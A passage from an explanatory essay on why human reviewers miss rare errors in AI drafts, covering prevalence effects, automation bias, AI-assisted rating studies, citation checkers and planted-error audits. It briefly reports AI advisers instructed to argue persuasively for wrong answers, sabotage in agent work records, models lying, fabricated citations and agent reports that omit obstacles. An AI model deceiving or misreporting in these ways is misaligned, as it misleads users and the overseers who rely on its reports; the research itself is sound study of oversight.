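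The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two readings. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful, because no patient depended on the result. A comparison that varied only prevalence would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and few would read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. Wolfe reports similar results for newly trained airport screeners and for cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

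The frequency of each kind of target also seems to matter. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A reviewer who corrects something in every AI draft, usually the style, may therefore still be poor at catching a wrong drug dose if wrong doses turn up once a year.

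### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14) when targets were rare than when about half of the displays contained one. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as novices'. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

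People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) attributes the low-prevalence effect to both changes, which are also part of the model of visual search described earlier. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look directly at fewer objects in that case.

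When a reviewer stops reading earlier, the results can look as if they had adopted a stricter criterion. Suppose the reviewer from the start, who flags 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones, now stops after reading 80% of each document. The hit rate falls to 0.48 and the false alarm rate to 0.04. By the usual measures, the criterion appears to rise from 0.70 to 0.90 and sensitivity to fall from 1.90 to 1.70, although the reviewer judges every claim they read exactly as before. To tell earlier stopping from a stricter criterion, researchers need a record of what the reviewer read and for how long.

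Researchers still disagree about how much early stopping contributes to misses. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it as the explanation for misses in searches of moving displays. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to answer more slowly, one of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, did not help. But Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Rich and colleagues in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. Some laboratory misses are slips of habit. After pressing "absent" dozens of times, people press it again and immediately realise they just saw a target.

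If reviewers do stop too early, they may be learning when to stop from the errors they find. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, point out that searchers without feedback learn only about the targets they find. Their experiments suggest that how quickly people find those targets affects how long they keep searching when they find nothing. A reviewer who mostly catches misspellings, which take seconds to spot, might learn to stop before noticing a contradiction between two paragraphs.

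Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after every display whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Most reviewers never learn which errors they missed, so the shift may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

Without feedback, people sometimes shift the other way. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items one at a time into categories, and as one category became rarer, they expanded it to include items they had previously excluded. A reviewer who rarely finds a real error might similarly begin to flag harmless wording. In visual search, though, withholding feedback has usually removed the shift toward caution without reversing it.

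Reviewers can also give themselves feedback by looking up references, since each genuine one is further evidence that false ones are rare. The prevalence effect may therefore be strongest in the reviewers who check most. Researchers could test this by recording how many sources each reviewer opens as a run of correct drafts gets longer.

### How strict should a reviewer be?

Suppose the reviewer in the opening example sees mostly correct drafts for months, and their criterion (c) rises from 0.70 to 1.20 while their sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.90. Their hit rate falls from 0.60 to about 0.40, so they miss 12 of the 20 false claims instead of 8. Their false alarms fall from 49 to about 15.

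The reviewer might reasonably see this as an improvement. Whether it is one depends on the costs. For every false claim there are 49 true ones, so before looking at a claim, the odds that it is false are 1 to 49. Let L be how many times more likely the reviewer's level of suspicion is for a false claim than for a true one. Flagging the claim is worthwhile if

L / 49 > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

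With two bell curves of equal width, L at the threshold is e^(d′c). The best criterion is therefore

c = ln(49 × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) / d′

If the two mistakes are equally bad, c is 3.89 / 1.90, or about 2.05. The table shows how bad a miss would have to be for each criterion to be the best choice.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False claims missed | False alarms | Best choice if one miss costs as much as |
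|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 3 | 168 | 49 false alarms |
| 0.70 | 60% | 8 | 49 | 13 false alarms |
| 1.20 | 40% | 12 | 15 | 5 false alarms |
| 2.05 | 14% | 17 | 1 | 1 false alarm |

If missing a false claim is as bad as objecting to a true one, an ideal reviewer would catch only about 14% of the false claims. That reviewer would make about 19 mistakes in total, compared with 57 for the reviewer in the base case and 20 for someone who approved everything unread. Even an attentive reviewer can therefore be rational to let most errors through.

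Organisations usually care far more about a missed error than about a false alarm, but the reviewer may not. A false alarm takes up ten minutes of the reviewer's time and may annoy a colleague, while a miss has no consequences for the reviewer if nobody discovers it. An employer who wants a criterion of 0.70 has to make a miss matter to the reviewer about 13 times as much as a false alarm.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors when the model improves. Suppose a new model makes only 2 false claims in 1,000, while the reviewer's sensitivity and the relative weight of misses and false alarms stay as they were in the base case. The best criterion rises to about 1.92, and the hit rate falls from 60% to 17%. Readers are still better off because fewer than two false claims get through instead of eight, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the model.

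People adjust less than would be optimal under this calculation. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists called 20% of the inserted normal mammograms abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Together with the miss rates, these figures imply criteria of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. At a prevalence of 1%, a criterion of 0.16 is best for a reader who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. A reader who kept to that ratio in the laboratory would have flagged nearly everything. The radiologists were right to weigh misses heavily in the clinic, but they still missed 30% of the cancers there.

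Rewards can partly counteract the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets earned unequal rewards than when they all earned the same. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger influence.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Long before AI drafts existed, psychologists studying vigilance found that people monitoring displays detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. Caruso and colleagues note that early experiments by Baddeley and Colquhoun also traced this effect to the criterion. But Wolfe points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief. Someone whose mind wanders for three seconds can miss a blip entirely, whereas a mammogram or a paragraph stays in view until the reviewer moves on. Lapses of attention should therefore cause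 fewer missed errors in review, provided that the reviewer notices the lapse and rereads.

A second body of research concerns people who supervise automatic systems. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge argued that when machines take over routine work, the people left to step in when something goes wrong lose the practice they need to do it well. Later researchers distinguished two failures. Automation complacency means monitoring a trusted system less closely, especially under a heavy workload. Automation bias means accepting a system's recommendation over one's own correct judgement.

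Complacency and the prevalence effect are hard to separate because a reliable system rarely makes errors. The two explanations predict different results when errors are common but people trust the system anyway. The simulation in which physicians missed errors in replies to patients comes close to that case. Errors were common, so rarity within the task can't explain the misses, although the physicians may have expected few errors from the start.

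People can also distrust a system that is right. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes 45 cancers that the second of two readers missed. In 13 of them, an AI system acting as first reader had flagged the cancer, but the second reader dismissed the flag.

### When reviewers get help from AI

Organisations increasingly offer reviewers an AI assistant, partly because the material has become too long and complicated for people to check alone. An assistant is useful mainly if it and the reviewer make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 questions from eight collections. Some questions asked for facts, and others asked people to judge an AI system's behaviour, such as whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The researchers collected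 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters, with three raters answering each question in each of three conditions. They treated each group of three as a committee and used its most common answer.

In one condition, raters worked alone. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, in random order and without showing which it ranked highest. In the last, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater.

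Without help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but they didn't always fail on the same questions. On 12.7% of all questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Committees with candidate answers were right 61.7% of the time, almost the same as without them. But their accuracy was 20.6% instead of 36.7% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and 7.3 points higher on questions that it got right. In every 1,000 questions, they corrected about 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors and made about 48 fewer errors of their own where Sonnet was right, so these changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

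The pattern was similar with subtasks. Overall accuracy was 64.5%, two percentage points higher than without help, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help.

These figures also give a rough estimate of sensitivity and criterion if we count a correct answer where the model was wrong as a hit, and a wrong answer where the model was right as a false alarm.

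| Help | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 16.4% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 10.9% | 0.45 | 1.01 |

Committees with either kind of help departed from the model's answer less readily. With subtasks, they could tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones about as well as without help, so their criterion seems to have shifted. With candidate answers, they also seem to have become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. These estimates are rough because many questions had more than two possible answers, and because raters without help never saw the model's answer and so could not object to it.

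The comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the raters themselves may have differed. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the model caused a difference. Finally, the researchers judged right and wrong by answers each model gave on its own, which were not always the ones raters saw.

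Some details suggest how the help went wrong. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about which reply a user preferred, both worse than chance. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer were presumably more convincing than its reasons for the right one. With subtasks, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers on questions about different cultures, so raters mostly reviewed its work and had little to add.

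The most worrying result for safety concerns the plans for robots. Committees without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for committees given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks. Both groups that had help were better than the unaided committees at recognising safe plans, which is what we would expect if they had become slower to object.

### Tasks on which assistance helped

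The averages conceal large gains on some tasks. The table gives the committees' accuracy on the questions that the researchers held back for testing.

| Task | No help | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to treat groups of people differently | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
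| Facts about different cultures | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Whether a robot's plan is unsafe | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Whether a model is lying | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Factual questions that call for a web search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

Accuracy was more than 30 points higher on the questions about when to treat groups differently, which Shi and colleagues based on legislation and medical sources. Few raters would know these rules, and Sonnet by itself scored 84.5%. On another task, which was to find sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, individual raters scored 56.0% without help, 64.8% with candidate answers and 68.6% with subtasks.

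The worst result came from the factual questions. The assistants had no web access, but the instructions did not clearly forbid raters from using the web. Some raters may have chosen one of Sonnet's candidates instead of searching for the answer. An assistant seems to help most when it provides information that the reviewer could not easily find, and to do harm when it replaces a check that the reviewer would otherwise have made.

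The form of the help matters too. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. A study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues found that subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, where they covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. People performed better with the model than on their own, but no better than the model alone.

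### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used four experiments to test whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

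In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. The students had been unsure about the last question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. A bad record therefore reduced the adviser's influence, but even four errors in a row did not eliminate it.

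The students had noticed the errors, rating how often the adviser with the worst record was wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When there are only two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because one can choose the other answer. But many students seem to have judged each argument on its own and found it convincing. The adviser was no more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, and the students' accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

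Jones and colleagues report that when people received no feedback, consistently wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38%, which was not a statistically reliable difference. Working without feedback is closer to the situation of most reviewers, who rarely find out what they missed. In the last experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

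These experiments tested systems set up to persuade, so they probably overstate how far an ordinary assistant would mislead a reviewer. They also help explain why the effects of feedback vary so much between experiments. Feedback teaches people how often to expect an error, so they learn to doubt an assistant that is usually wrong and to stop objecting to one that is rarely wrong.

### How people describe their own lapses

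For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking properly. Several said they chose to check less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had done well so far. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Others noticed that they hadn't checked properly only after something had gone wrong. One began checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

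Interviews with twelve people can't show how common such lapses are, and people best remember the ones that had consequences. The researchers therefore followed the interviews with an experiment in which 36 people who knew Python supervised an AI agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. In two others, a defect made the checks fail, and in the last two the code had no defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

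Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. They were usually confident about the rest, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the required checks, so laziness was not the main problem. But the extra work often could not have exposed the defect. For example, some ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, a participant ran a test that revealed the defect but did not recognise what the result meant.

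Rarity can't explain these misses either, because four of the six tasks contained a defect. But recent experience may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks tested something that could have been wrong.

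## How to arrange human review around what people miss

A check can expose an error only if the error would change the check's result. Rerunning a program's supplied example won't reveal a defect that the example never triggers, and rereading the clinic summary won't reveal a wrong year. Different errors therefore need different review steps, and the table pairs common kinds of error with steps that address why people miss them.

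| Kind of error | Why reviewers miss it | Review step that fits | Tested on AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or contradiction on the page | They read what they expect | Separate readings for named kinds of error | Not directly |
| False or altered reference | They don't look it up | Automatic lookup, then a person opens whatever it flags | The software, yes; people using it, hardly |
| Wrong name, number or date | It resembles the right one | Comparison of each detail with the source | Partly, with a model suggesting errors for people to check |
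| Unrequested change during an edit | Nothing draws attention to it | Marked differences | Apparently not |
| Omission | There is nothing on the page to notice | List of required content, or a search that starts from the source | Mainly with models as reviewers |
| Wrong overall judgement, such as a diagnosis | The draft supplies an answer first | Reviewer records a judgement before seeing the draft | One study, in which nobody saw the AI's version first |
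| Obstacle missing from an agent's report | The report reads as complete | Check of the agent's log | Partly |
| Any rare error | They expect to find nothing | Planted errors | Apparently not, but airports use the method |

The evidence in the last column is thin. Researchers have tested reference-lookup software and text-checking models much more than they have tested the people who use them. Most of the other steps are inferences from experiments with letters, photographs and baggage.

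### Looking up references

Reviewers rarely look up references, even though each one takes only a minute or two, so this is an obvious job for software. A program extracts each reference from a document and searches for it in databases such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar. It flags any reference that it can't find or whose details don't match the record.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of these programs on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or an identifier that led nowhere. I calculated the sensitivity in the last column from their counts.

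| Program | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.86 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 1.60 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 1.44 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.69 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.06 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it also flagged half of the good ones. HalRef flagged good and bad references at about the same rate, so its flags were useless in this test. This may be partly because it is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences. The programs often misread references in PDF files, and their databases don't cover everything that people cite.

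False alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where bad references are much rarer than in this test. Suppose a paper cites 39 works and one is false. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag about 19 genuine references along with the false one. At two minutes per reference, a reviewer would need 40 minutes to check the flags, about half the time needed to check all 39 references. Because nearly all the flags would be false alarms, the reviewer could also learn to dismiss them without looking.

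Looking up references after review can catch citations to non-existent works that reviewers missed. Badalova and Mayr report that the ACL 2026 conference checked the final versions of its accepted papers and found such citations in more than 100 of them, though nobody knows how many the check missed.

The program should compare the title, authors and identifier separately, because many altered references have a real title or a working link. A match on all three shows only that the source exists. Some of the false claims in KPMG's report cited real articles, so for any claim that matters, a person has to open the source and read the relevant passage.

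### Marking what an edit changed

Software can mark every difference between two versions of a text, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember the original. This helps less when the model has rewritten more. If the model shortened the clinic summary and reworded every sentence, nearly all of the text would be marked, and the change from £400 to £40 would be almost as hard to find as without the marks.

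The manager could avoid this by asking the model for a list of replacements and having ordinary software apply them, so that nothing outside the list can change. If the text needs thorough rewriting, software could extract the names, numbers and dates from both versions and show only those that differ. The manager would then see that 400 had disappeared and 40 had appeared. This comparison would not catch a dropped "not" or a missing qualification. An editor can paste only the requested change onto the original photograph, so that the station clock stays as it was.

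Marks may also lead reviewers to skip the unmarked text, and an edit can make an unchanged sentence false. If a model deletes a paragraph about postal reminders, a later reference to "both methods" no longer makes sense. The reviewer should therefore read all of a short document after checking the marks.

### Naming the errors to look for

"Check this for errors" is a broad instruction, and people searching photographs missed broadly defined targets more often than specific ones, especially when the broadly defined targets were rare. A reviewer could instead read once for numbers and dates, once for names, and once for contradictions. Separate readings should keep easy errors from distracting reviewers from harder ones. However, they take longer, and reviewers may still miss types of errors that nobody thought to list.

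An experiment with models suggests that it would also be safer to ask reviewers to list errors before giving a verdict. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked models to find statements in news summaries that the source article did not support. Models that first decided whether a summary contained any error, and only then listed the errors, tended to do worse than models that listed errors straight away, because they passed too many faulty summaries at the first step. People may not behave in the same way, but a review form that opens with "Is this draft acceptable?" could also lead reviewers to pass faulty drafts.

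### Recording a judgement before seeing the draft

A reviewer who forms a view before reading the AI's version has something to compare it with. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) tried this order with 104 first-year medical students at Yale. Each student took a history from an actor playing a patient, examined the actor and wrote a note. Then 47 of them received an AI scribe's note, made from the recording, and submitted a revised version of their own. Raters who did not know which version they were reading scored ten parts of each note from 0 to 100.

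The revision made little difference to nine of the ten parts, but the average score for the chief complaint, a short statement of why the patient came, fell from 69 to 60. The number of students with a fully acceptable entry fell from 21 to 16. To get full marks, the entry had to say how long the patient had had the symptom, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes included this in the chief complaint. Some students had probably replaced their own complete entry with the AI's shorter one. With ten comparisons, though, one result of this size could be due to chance.

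Talwalkar suggests that the AI notes may have had so little effect on quality because the students wrote their own notes first. The study can't confirm this, because no group saw the AI's note before writing. The students' notes were also good to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

Writing a full note first uses up most of the time a scribe is meant to save. A shorter record might keep much of the benefit. Before opening a drafted reply, a doctor could write down the most serious condition the patient's message might indicate. Having written "ketoacidosis?", the doctor would be unlikely to send advice about a stomach virus. This would not help a doctor who never thought of ketoacidosis. The approach also needs testing. Shi and colleagues also propose asking for a human judgement before showing the AI's advice, but they did not test it.

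### Lists of required content

The missing duration was found in the Yale study because the scoring criteria required a duration. A list of required content gives reviewers something specific to look for when checking for omissions. A clinic's list for replies to patients might include how urgent the problem is and when to seek emergency care. Reviewers can tick boxes without checking the draft, so it would be better to have them copy the relevant words from it. A reviewer who has to fill in a "Duration" field will notice if there is nothing to copy.

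A fixed list covers only what every document of that type should contain. To find a missing fact specific to one patient, such as a remark about weight loss, the reviewer has to start from the recording or transcript, list the important facts, and look for each one in the note. That can take as long as writing the note. An organisation could do this for its riskiest documents and for a random sample of the rest, which would at least show how much the drafts leave out.

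For an AI agent's report, the equivalent source is the log of what the agent did. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues of AI systems that carry out research. Failures were often hard to detect from the final papers, but auditing was much more effective with the full logs and code. A treasurer checking an agent's total could start with the log's list of opened files, where the absence of a March file would be easier to see than in the report.

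### Planting errors to estimate how many remain

To find out how well any of these steps works, an organisation can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose it plants 50 errors in a batch of drafts. The reviewers find 30 of them, a hit rate of 60%, and also find 12 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

real errors in the batch ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found = 12 × 50 / 30 = 20

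so about eight real errors remain.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, traces the method to counts of wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, then estimate the population from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. The report credits H. D. Mills with the idea of planting known bugs in a program to serve as the tagged fish.

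The estimate is less precise than it looks. With 50 planted errors, a measured hit rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 72%, so there could be from 17 to 26 real errors. Chance variation in how many real errors the reviewers found widens the range further.

A more serious problem is that the planted errors may be easier to find than the real ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 12 real errors they found came from about 40, so about 28 remain instead of eight. This is a realistic worry, since GPT-5.4 did much better on planted newspaper errors than on errors that editors had missed. The 1977 report warns that when some bugs are harder to find than others, the estimate may in effect count only the easier ones.

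Mixing kinds of error can cause the same mistake. Suppose the planted errors were 25 misspellings, of which reviewers found 24, and 25 dropped qualifications, of which they found 6. The overall hit rate is still 60%. If the 12 real errors they found were six of each kind, the separate estimates are about 6 misspellings and 25 dropped qualifications, or 31 errors in all. Organisations should plant several kinds of error and estimate each kind separately. The best errors to plant are probably real model errors that someone found by thoroughly checking drafts against their sources.

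### What airports learned from projecting false threats

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports do this to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance.

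In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software projected a threat onto 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately showed whether it was a projected one. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it.

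The airport also paid people to try to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of them. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on projected threats had about 1.5 times an average screener's odds of catching a real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, perhaps because some projected images look artificial. Planted errors may therefore be better for comparing reviewers, or for tracking one reviewer over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

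Comparing reviewers fairly takes many planted errors. In the first half-year, 93 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners had become so good at finding projected threats that their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images before this happens. They also advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 projected threats. A reviewer who reads 20 AI drafts a day, with one planted error in every ten drafts, would see 100 planted errors in ten working weeks.

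Planting errors can also improve detection, at least of errors like the planted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search displays of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. In another experiment, planting mostly one letter and sometimes the other raised the overall hit rate on real targets from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not inspect more of the display. If all the planted errors are misspellings, reviewers may likewise get better at finding misspellings but not other errors.

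The students were also shown far more planted targets than an employer would want in real work. In the eye-tracking experiment, a quarter of the displays contained one. Becker and colleagues found that planting helped by making targets seem more common, so planting one error in every thirty drafts might not help much.

Planting errors carries risks. A planted error could end up in a patient's record, so software should keep the clean draft and restore it before anyone can sign. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once feedback shows that the system projected nothing. The airport also had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Organisations that plant errors in drafts should count how often reviewers object to correct text, or they may reward people for objecting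 to everything.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose two readers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 16% (0.40 × 0.40). But some errors are hard for everyone, so their misses probably overlap. If r is the correlation between their misses and m is the miss rate of each, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's, and 0.60 between two models' mistakes. These correlations come from judgements on a mixed set of questions, not from a search for errors in drafts, so the figures in the table are only illustrative.

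| Correlation between readers | Errors both miss, out of 100 | Errors the second reader adds | Total estimated from the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 | 100 |
| 0.41 (person and model) | 26 | 14 | 79 |
| 0.60 (two models) | 30 | 10 | 71 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The last column applies the method for counting fish to two readers, treating the errors the first reader finds as the tagged fish. This method needs no planted errors, but it gives the right total of 100 only if the readers miss errors independently. If both find the same easy errors, the large overlap makes the estimate of how many remain too low.

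A second reader also adds false alarms. In the base case from the start, a reviewer catches 60% of false claims and flags 49 of 980 true ones. Two such readers whose hits and false alarms both correlate at 0.41 would together catch 74% of the false claims and flag about 76 true ones. A single reader with the same sensitivity could also catch 74% by flagging claims more readily, but would flag just over 100 true ones. The second reader is the better option if false alarms cause serious problems and the organisation can spare twice the reading time.

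Real pairs of readers may fall short of these figures. Becker and colleagues report that experiments have produced mixed results on whether having two people search reduces misses of rare targets. Readers may also check less carefully when they know someone else will check too. The second reader should at least not see the first one's marks. Giving the readers different tasks should also reduce the overlap in what they miss. One could read the draft for contradictions while the other starts from the source and looks for facts missing from the draft.

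*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how much the overlap between reviewers can depend on the kind of error. Six AI review systems looked for errors that researchers had planted in astrophysics papers, and the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two of the best systems had a correlation of 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 for citation errors and for numerical errors. Each of these two systems was the best of the six at finding one of those kinds of error.

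An organisation can use its own material to measure how much its reviewers' errors overlap with the model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals do this by testing clinicians and models on the same cases. This requires cases with known answers and a new test whenever a vendor changes the model. The paper also cites evidence that the cancers radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms tend to be hard for AI too.

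### Machine checkers and their blind spots

A model is a much cheaper second reader than a person. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 documents and programs containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and a model from another developer found 56.7%. The second model may simply have been better, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

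Adding more models as checkers may not help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models judged how pairs of sentences were related. On one of the three tests, all 32 disagreed with the human answer on the same 38 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. Some of these items may have been difficult or ambiguous. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automatic grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the grader's confident errors. When several models agree that a draft is sound, the reviewer should treat their agreement as much weaker evidence than several independent opinions.

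The accuracy of machine checkers also varies by model and task. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on passages, half of which contained a false detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would give 50%. Models were worse at identifying the wrong words and correcting them. On records of AI agents' work, the best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. Newer models will probably do better, but if a checker detects an error without locating it, the reviewer still has to find it.

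Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models checking a draft against its source often passed statements that were true but that the source did not contain. Suppose the clinic summary added that flu vaccines change from year to year. A model may accept this because it is true, although the annual report never mentions it. That addition is harmless, but the same kind of error in a medical note could credit a doctor with standard advice that the patient never received. The models also flagged details that a summary had left out, although they were instructed to check only what it included. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and the best had an F1 score of 0.67.

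The same researchers also divided the work by asking a model to suggest as many possible errors as it could, then deciding themselves which were real. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier human annotation had missed at least 24% of the errors. Of 500 summaries that people had labelled free of errors, 128 contained at least one. People who only judge a model's suggestions will still miss whatever the model doesn't suggest, so they should read the draft themselves first.

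Letting software choose between the person and the model is less promising. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, forms of help and measures of confidence. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the person or the model, whichever was better. When the two disagree, someone should look at the evidence instead of accepting the more confident answer.

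Mathematicians can use a much stricter machine checker, called a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so plausible wording makes no difference. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that AI agents had produced a checkable version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages that mathematicians had long accepted. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Medical notes and news summaries can't be checked in a comparable way.

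### Time, workload and the authority to reject

*AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, that checking is so tiring because reviewers can't tell when to stop. Writers usually know when their work is finished, but reviewers don't know whether a draft contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A fixed set of steps gives reviewers a stopping point and lets a manager estimate how long review should take.

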